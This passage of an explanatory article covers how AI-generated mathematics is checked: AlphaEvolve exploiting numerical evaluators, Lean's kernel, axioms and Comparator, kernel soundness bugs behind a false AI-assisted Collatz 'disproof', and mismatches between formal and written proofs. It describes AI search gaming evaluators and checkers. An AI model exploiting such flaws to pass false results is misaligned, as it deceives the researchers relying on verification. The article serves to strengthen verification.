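∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx,

stays as large as possible for every shift t from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the total area under |f|. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

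Numerical integration evaluates a function at a limited number of points and assumes that the function doesn't change sharply between them. A function with a very narrow spike at each of those points can seem to have a large area when its true area is almost zero. On this problem, an existing proof shows that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, so any higher score means the evaluator is wrong. A builder should program the evaluator to flag any score that violates a proved limit. This check catches only the most blatant exploits, because a false score of 0.40 would pass it and look like a breakthrough.

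Georgiev and colleagues didn't rerun this problem, but they say they would instead allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. This setup had worked on their related problems, and it should work here because the overlap between a step function and its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of the step width to the next. The overlap's highest and lowest values must therefore occur at those multiples or at the ends of the range, so a finite list of sums gives the exact answer. Because the evaluator can measure every allowed candidate exactly, there are no gaps between sample points for a search to exploit.

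A finer grid makes the leaky positivity checks described earlier more reliable, but the function can still dip below zero between two grid points. A bound on the slope limits how far it can dip. If the grid points are 0.001 apart and the slope is never steeper than 10, every point is within 0.0005 of a grid point, so the function can't fall more than 0.005 below the nearest tested value. An evaluator can therefore prove that the function is never negative by checking that it is at least 0.005 at every grid point.

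For another problem, the evaluator had to find the last place where a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast version, which they call leaky, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable version that uses exact fractions. For a related problem about bounds for sphere packings, they could not define the verifier without fractions and extra digits. They computed the area covered by overlapping triangles with a standard geometry library, then confirmed the results by sampling points. Two methods that work differently are unlikely to share a flaw, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than an exact calculation.

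### Making the final check strict

A lenient evaluator can still be useful for guiding the search. Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. They report that a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs. Acceptance can then depend on a separate, strict verifier, which only has to run on the few candidates that might be records.

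For the 26 circles, a strict verifier is easy to write. Every published coordinate is a finite decimal and therefore a fraction, and a program can calculate with fractions exactly. Two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) don't overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

Squaring both sides avoids the square root in the distance, so no step requires rounding. The whole check covers 325 pairs and 104 wall conditions.

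A packing will fail this test if the search used the evaluator's tolerance to let circles overlap slightly, but shrinking the circles usually fixes this. If the evaluator allowed 0.000001 per pair and at the walls, reducing every radius by 0.000001 removes all the overlaps. This lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026, so a packing with a sum of 2.6358 would still be well above the old record of 2.6340. If the shrunken packing no longer beats the old record, the apparent improvement came from the tolerance.

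Checking AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions can be reduced to a problem about whole numbers. The search minimized the total overlap in floating-point arithmetic, where reaching exactly zero is often impossible. Georgiev and colleagues say that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. The published solution lists 593 points with integer coordinates, none of them at the origin. Google DeepMind proves that if the smallest distance between any two points is at least the greatest distance of any point from the origin, spheres centred in those directions can all touch a central sphere without overlapping.

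The proof is short. For two points x and y, the condition gives |x − y|² ≥ max(|x|², |y|²). Expanding the left side and rearranging gives 2x·y ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|, so the angle between the two directions is at least 60 degrees, the minimum at which two equal spheres fit side by side. A verifier has to compare 175,528 squared distances with 593 squared lengths, all whole numbers.

Some quantities, such as sines or most integrals, can't be written as fractions. Interval arithmetic handles these by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounding outwards. The square root of 2, for instance, becomes the interval from 1.41421 to 1.41422. The verifier accepts a candidate only if the condition holds for every value in the interval. If the interval is too wide to decide, the verifier repeats the calculation with more digits. The only drawbacks are slower checks and some false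 rejections.

### A valid example may not be the best one

An exact check proves that a construction is valid and has the stated score, but not that nothing better exists. In 11 dimensions, the 593 spheres prove that the kissing number is at least 593, but the best proved upper limit is 868. A search for examples can only raise the lower limit. Reducing the upper limit requires a proof about every possible arrangement. In a few dimensions, such proofs have established the exact maximum. Oleg Musin, for example, proved that it is 24 in four dimensions.

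Failing to find a better construction is only weak evidence that the current one is optimal. In 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on a constant about functions from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 by a different method. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces. They think more pieces would raise the bound further. The only proved upper bound is 1.

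Problems with known answers allow a more direct test. Mathematicians have proved that a constant in a classical inequality is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's search reached 1.5080, and another version, given hints from the literature, reached about 1.533. Both results were valid lower bounds, but without the proof, nobody could have told from the search how far they were from the true value.

### A pattern may not be a theorem

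Some searches look for a formula that works for infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for such formulas for Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In their version, coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, so each space has only finitely many points. The evaluator built each proposed set for many large primes and scored it by its average size relative to the whole space.

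In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its size is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, a formula that another AI system, Deep Think, derived along with a proof. At p = 5, both the formula and a direct count of the set's points give 53. Agreement at several primes gave the researchers some confidence in the formula. For certainty, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into one that Lean could verify. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

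*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the Busy Beaver problem to show that a rule can fit a vast amount of data and still be wrong. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a short table of instructions. The Busy Beaver problem asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it halts. On the study's list, 1,094 six-state machines are unresolved. Running a machine can prove that it halts but not that it will run forever.

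Dos Santos and colleagues simulated each unresolved machine for five million steps and had a language model write a rule, in the form of a short program, that predicts how the blocks of symbols on the tape change. A rule advanced only if it predicted every recorded change correctly. On 52 machines, the model found at least two such rules. The system proved rules in Lean for 26 of these machines, 11 of which had no documented earlier analysis. For the other 26, the rules that fitted all the data are still conjectures. The proved rules turn the question of whether a machine halts into one about arithmetic, but they don't answer it.

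One machine, known as Antihydra, shows what data can miss. Its behaviour comes down to two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. The model's first rule was:

- if b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2;
- if b is odd, subtract 1 from a and replace b with 3(b − 1)/2 + 3.

This gives (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on, matching the machine's behavior exactly. But the rule fails if b is odd when a is 0, because a would become −1 and a block of symbols can't have a negative length. If odd and even values of b are about equally common, a moves away from 0 by an average of half a unit per step. Dos Santos and colleagues say that billions of steps of simulation may never produce this exception, so a longer run wouldn't have helped much.

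They instead gave the model a tool that starts the machine from any tape the model chooses, including tapes the machine might never reach by itself. The machine halted when started with a = 0 and b = 9, so the model could add the missing case. Antihydra halts only in that case, and nobody knows whether it ever reaches that case from its normal starting point.

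## Accepting a proof because a proof checker passed it

A rule like the ones for Antihydra needs a formal proof, which a program called a proof checker can confirm mechanically. In AI mathematics that checker is usually Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has worked on the language since July 2023, according to its *About* page. Most proofs in Lean draw on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems.

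### How Lean checks a proof

Many programming languages use types to catch mistakes. A function that takes a whole number, for instance, won't accept text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value, or term, of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that the term has the right type.

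This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that for every natural number n, there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The third line is the proof, a pair whose first part is the value of k, here n. The second part has to be a proof that n + n = 2n, and `by omega` runs a program called omega to find one. Programs that write parts of proofs are called tactics. If the third line had n + 1 instead of n, omega would fail and Lean would report an error.

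Users don't have to trust omega, because the term it produces goes to the kernel, a small program that checks the whole proof again by a fixed set of rules. Wherever the proof applies an earlier theorem, the kernel works out what that theorem requires and compares it with what the proof supplies. If a bug made omega produce a bad term, the kernel should reject it. The kernel checks proofs written by hand in the same way, since both styles end in one term, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains. The design also suits language models, which are another untrusted source of terms, and Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, call it a natural fit for AI.

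The kernel also accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. A file can declare more axioms, and the kernel accepts those too, even if one is the theorem the file is supposed to prove.

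### How a prover learns from the verdict

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that translated the Kakeya proof into Lean, depends on the checker at every step of its search. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published the paper about it in November 2025.

During a proof, Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved. AlphaProof's neural network reads the goals and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new list of goals, and the proof is finished when the list is empty. Because many tactics are possible at each point, AlphaProof searches a tree of them. The network also estimates how much work each branch still needs, and the search concentrates on the promising ones.

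The proof checker's response to each tactic gives the search more guidance than a single pass or fail on the whole proof. Unlike the scores in AlphaEvolve, the response doesn't measure how close the proof is to completion, because one remaining goal can be much harder than five others. AlphaProof has to learn from experience which goals are close to solved.

AlphaProof gets that experience by trying to prove or disprove a huge number of formal statements, most of which a language model has translated from informal problems. When Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof trains on the steps that led to it, so it proposes similar steps more often. Mistranslated statements are still useful for practice, because their proofs can still be valid. For the Olympiad itself, people translated the problems by hand because the statements had to be right. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variations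 and trains on them while it works on the original.

Training of this kind would also reward AlphaProof for exploiting any flaw in Lean. As with the circle packings, a quick check (here an ordinary Lean build) can guide the search, but the final proof should have to pass a stricter check.

### From a finished proof to an accepted one

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions for judging Lean code, particularly code that an AI wrote. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which usually takes a human expert to answer, and the second is whether the code compiles. The Lean and Mathlib communities also made four checks on a very large proof in November 2026. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists them as the formulation of the problem, the compilation of the code, the match between the theorem proved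 and the theorem expected, and the validity of the proof.

After settling on the formal statement and before opening the submission, a team should write the statement in a short file of its own, with `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) where the proof would go. For the example above, this file would contain the first two lines and `sorry` in place of the third. The proposer then supplies a second file with the same theorem and a real proof.

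Lean is a general-purpose language, and a project can run its own code while it compiles. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in the software can destroy files or spoil the verification. Such code could, for example, edit the team's statement so that the later steps check a different theorem. The build should therefore run in a sandbox, which limits what the code can read and change.

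A correct proof can fail to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, tried to compile it and ran out of memory. Rejecting the proof then would have been a false rejection. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile.

The acceptance rule should depend on the axioms a theorem uses, not on a clean build. Lean compiles a file even when `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, giving only a warning. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a single `sorry` in a minor lemma also lets every result that depends on it compile. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists everything that a theorem assumes, directly or through other theorems, including any leftover `sorry`. In ordinary mathematics, only the three standard axioms should appear.

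In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The lines used a feature that lets the compiler do a calculation in place of the kernel and records the result as an axiom. For one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. This gave the firm a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel had no bug, and the proof's axiom list contained a fourth entry beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which would have alerted anyone who checked the list.

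**Exporting and comparing the proof.** A hostile submission might tamper with the command that prints the axioms. The team should therefore export the proof as plain data and check it where none of the submission's code can run. Lean's *Comparator*, which Lean FRO launched in June 2026, automates this. It came out of a series of AI mathematics competitions.

Comparator builds the team's file and the proposer's file separately, each in a sandbox that can read the disk but write to very little of it, and exports both. It then confirms that the two theorems state the same thing, including every definition that the statement depends on, so the proposer can't keep the text `n + n = 2 * k` but change the meaning of the plus sign. After that, it confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again.

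A pass is only as reliable as the trusted base it depends on. The files that the team's own statement imports must be sound, and nobody must have compiled the submission on that machine outside the sandbox beforehand. The sandbox, kernel, operating system and hardware must all work correctly, and the user account must not have special privileges.

Comparator can also pass a useless answer if the challenge leaves a definition blank for the proposer to fill in. In an example from Lean, the proposer must supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a proposer can supply the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. That proof is valid but doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so someone also has to read the answer.

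Comparator has an option to check the export with a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. With that option on, a false proof has to pass both kernels, so the team no longer depends on a single kernel being free of bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A false proof has passed both Lean's own kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The proof, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026, was an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture and contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

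skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's account of the cause. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated gap elsewhere. The false proof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the spot that Lean's kernel never examined. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Comparator on its own offered no protection, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for the corrected version.

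Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, every public bug report helps a proposer attack checkers that users haven't updated. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

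De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. A current version of nanoda would presumably have rejected the false proof.

Still, a second kernel adds less protection than it would if the two kernels' errors were independent. In that case, if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a given false proof, both would accept it only once in a million times. But a search for accepted proofs can combine a flaw in one kernel with a flaw in the other, as happened here. Kernels can also share flaws. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same gap as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from that kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper about it, had argued that soundness bugs usually sit in areas where the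 developer never considered that an error was possible, and porting code copies such oversights.

### More kernel bugs, and more kernels

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Lean's developers had fixed another on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit Hulin's bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe (Lean, 2026). The notes for version 4.33.0, which was released on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug and Hulin's. Two of the five could get a false proof past comparator unless an external checker such as nanoda also ran (Lean, 2026). Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more soundness issues found by adversarial testing with AI (Lean, 2026).

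Rechecking an exported proof with the same kernel can repeat a mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a bug in the official kernel, present in version 4.33.0, that made it derive a faulty rule from a definition. When the kernel replayed the exported proof, it derived the same faulty rule and accepted the proof again. Most kernels that derived the rule independently rejected the proof.

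People using Claude have also found seven such bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. The fixes made to Lean in 2026 don't mean that earlier Lean proofs are likely to be wrong. Exploiting the worst of these bugs took code that bypassed Lean's normal checks, and a mathematician writing an honest proof would be unlikely to produce such code by accident. However, a system rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to produce it.

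Since April 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena has tested independent checkers against each other. On 28 November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Haskell, Python and COBOL. Each had to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. The official kernel got all of these right, and nanoda also rejected every invalid proof. Others did worse, including one written in Python that accepted four invalid proofs. A second kernel is therefore worth adding only if it does well on such tests. Even a perfect result can't rule out flaws that the tests don't cover.

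Two of the entries, con-leche and con-ron, offer stronger assurance because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. But these proofs have to be checked too, and users still have to trust the compiler and hardware.

A team that accepts proofs over a long period should probably keep the exported files, so that when someone finds a kernel bug, the team can use the corrected kernels to recheck every proof it has accepted.

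### Thirteen million lines for Fermat

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The Lean proof Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how large a machine-written proof can get. The code is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard could compile it only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

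At that size, not every reader can repeat the check on a laptop. Checking time also depends on the checker. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, while the fastest independent kernel needs about one minute.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper with the argument.

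The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified that both the formal statement and the proof are correct, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, which already contained a definition of the hypothesis, so the formal statement was much easier to check than one built on new definitions. The communities ran several checkers on an inert export of the proof so that no code in the original files could interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

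Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. The table shows where those checks stood on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
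| Compare the theorems with the expected statements | Two independent tools found a match |
| Rebuild on an isolated machine with no network | Identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes |
| Check the full export with nanoda and con-leche | Both accepted it |
| Check every module with lean4lean | All passed |
| Replay the full export through the official kernel | Still running |

The communities' statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that had processed the export, but Sutherland's replay was still unfinished a day later. These were probably separate runs, and the official kernel had already accepted every module individually in Sutherland's tests. Five modules initially hit a computing limit in lean4lean but passed once he raised it, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). An automatic acceptance rule that treated every timeout as a failure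 would have rejected the proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also compiled the whole library. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that his run of nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The agreement of nanoda and con-leche is much stronger evidence than the lean4lean result, because lean4lean shares code and at least one past bug with the official kernel. A kernel bug could still explain these results only if all the checkers had wrongly accepted the proof.

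The five theorems go beyond the original Riemann hypothesis to include a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that contains the Riemann zeta function. They do not include the conjectures about still broader families.

### Shorter versions of the proof

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* said Lean's check was the closest thing to confirmation anyone could offer for the time being, because the proof was far too long for people to read. A few days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again written with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. Rubinstein finished checking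 the compact version the next day and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also went well.

The compact version has roughly one line for every 230 in the original, so most of the first library was unnecessary. Alpöge had said that the written proof would take more than 250,000 pages, but he withdrew that figure on 23 November, saying it had been a joke. A shorter proof is easier for other people to recheck and leaves less room for a hidden exploit. The checker also makes shortening safe, because Claude could cut and rearrange the argument freely and the kernel would reject any version that no longer worked.

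Mathematicians are still trying to understand the argument. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still lacked some intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, none of which a proof checker can provide.

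## Checking that the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker certifies only the statement it receives, and that statement may not be the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena gives a short example. This line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The Lean statement means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean lets people write false statements.

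This mistake is fairly harmless if the proposer has to supply a proof, since a false statement has none and the loop uses up its budget without accepting anything. It is worse if the proposer may also submit a disproof, because three zeros would then pass as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A statement that is too easy does more damage. This invented version requires positive numbers but gets the exponent wrong:

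```
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
  ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A faulty formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem might require only that, for any positive integers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for some exponent n > 2, rather than for all of them. This is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴. Either 3 or 4 is therefore a suitable exponent. A Lean proof of this would contain no `sorry`, use only the standard axioms and pass every kernel, but it would be wrong to accept it as a proof of Fermat's theorem.

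Lean's default values can also make a statement too easy to prove. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which an equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. They choose an equation that has a solution for every natural number, so no such n exists. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore compiles with n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

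### Long definitions are hard to check

A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the missing condition in Buzzard's example at once. Checking a statement is much harder when, unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, it needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, because an error in any of those definitions changes what the statement means.

The definitions behind a formal statement can be long. When Buzzard wrote his post in November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. It was proposed for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open library of formalized problems.

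The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

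He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is the proof in Axiom's code. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose, because that would add entries to the list, and a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

A statement can change even before anyone formalizes it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to a proof about quantum games that the auditors withdrew because it concerned the wrong formula. The original condition was about the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. An AI system that formalized the extracted text would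 have started from the same wrong condition.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

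Reports differ on how many of the 722 papers came with Lean code. Buzzard says around 45% did, or about 325 papers, but he also counts 290 theorems with code, which is 40% of 722. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure as about 42% of the main results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

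These figures are probably compatible, because they count different things (papers, theorems and main results). The numbers may also have changed between counts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promised to add formalizations as they became available. A reasonable summary is that between 40% and 50% of the manuscripts have some Lean code. Dividing the 290 theorems by the 372 families would give 78%, which is far too high.

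Lean may not have checked a manuscript's main theorem even if the manuscript comes with Lean code. In about 252 of Buzzard's 290 cases, or 35% of all the manuscripts, the code at least states the theorem, but in the other 38 or so it doesn't. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

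OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before all the formalizations were finished. No one had yet systematically compared the statements in the other 252 cases with the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting the statements themselves in some. Reports disagree about whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error.

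None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code made a difference. All three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error placed at random would probably have affected manuscripts without code anyway. The better argument for Lean code is that a complete formal proof can't contain a sign error that invalidates it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

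### A correct theorem with a different written proof

In manuscript 194, the formal theorem differs from the claimed one, so the claimed result remains unconfirmed. Even when the formal theorem matches the claim, the written proof can use a different argument from the formal proof. The theorem is then established, but the written proof could still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a proof that compiled. The successful compilation therefore did not confirm the original proof.

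This happened during the research for *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT's draft proof needed a map that never sends two inputs to the same output, but in one case its map did. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, had already produced a complete Lean proof when the researchers noticed the gap. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked, and used that map in the paper.

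### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth solution can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The company released a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues examined two estimates in the paper and found that neither matched its closest counterpart in the code.

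The first lemma, (8.19), concerns smooth functions F of two variables that repeat in both directions and have an average of zero. It solves Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by a constant times the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from the method. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving for φ means dividing each wave by a number that can be nearly as small as 1/(1 + |k|), which uses up one derivative. The paper uses three more to make the wave sizes shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that makes them shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which takes one more derivative than the paper needs. Since F has derivatives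 of every order, the extra one always exists, but the Lean proof's estimate is weaker than the paper's.

The other estimate, (10.19), is part of a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. It limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, and let A measure how steeply that difference varies. With C standing for a constant that doesn't depend on R, the limits are:

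- in the paper, (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)];
- in Lean, C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)].

The last terms agree once the paper's 1/R is multiplied out, but the Lean bound also depends on A. Another inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but removing A would require a bound on A in terms of B, so the paper's estimate doesn't follow from the Lean one.

Here too the proofs use different methods. The paper cites a known theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses only a simpler version of that theorem, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, and compensates with an inequality involving derivatives, which introduces A. This probably avoided having to formalize the cited theorem. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's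 holds at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows only that the theorem is correct, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

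On this evidence, the two sides barely disagree about the theorem. The mismatch matters mainly to readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. For instance, someone who needs estimate (8.19) with four extra derivatives can't rely on the Lean code for it.

Such mismatches are unsurprising, because a system that revises a Lean proof until it compiles isn't penalized for departing from the written argument. If a written step is wrong, the proof can't compile unless it departs from that step. Some mismatches are quick to find. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the two passages, it took just over three minutes on each, though checking its answers by hand took much longer.

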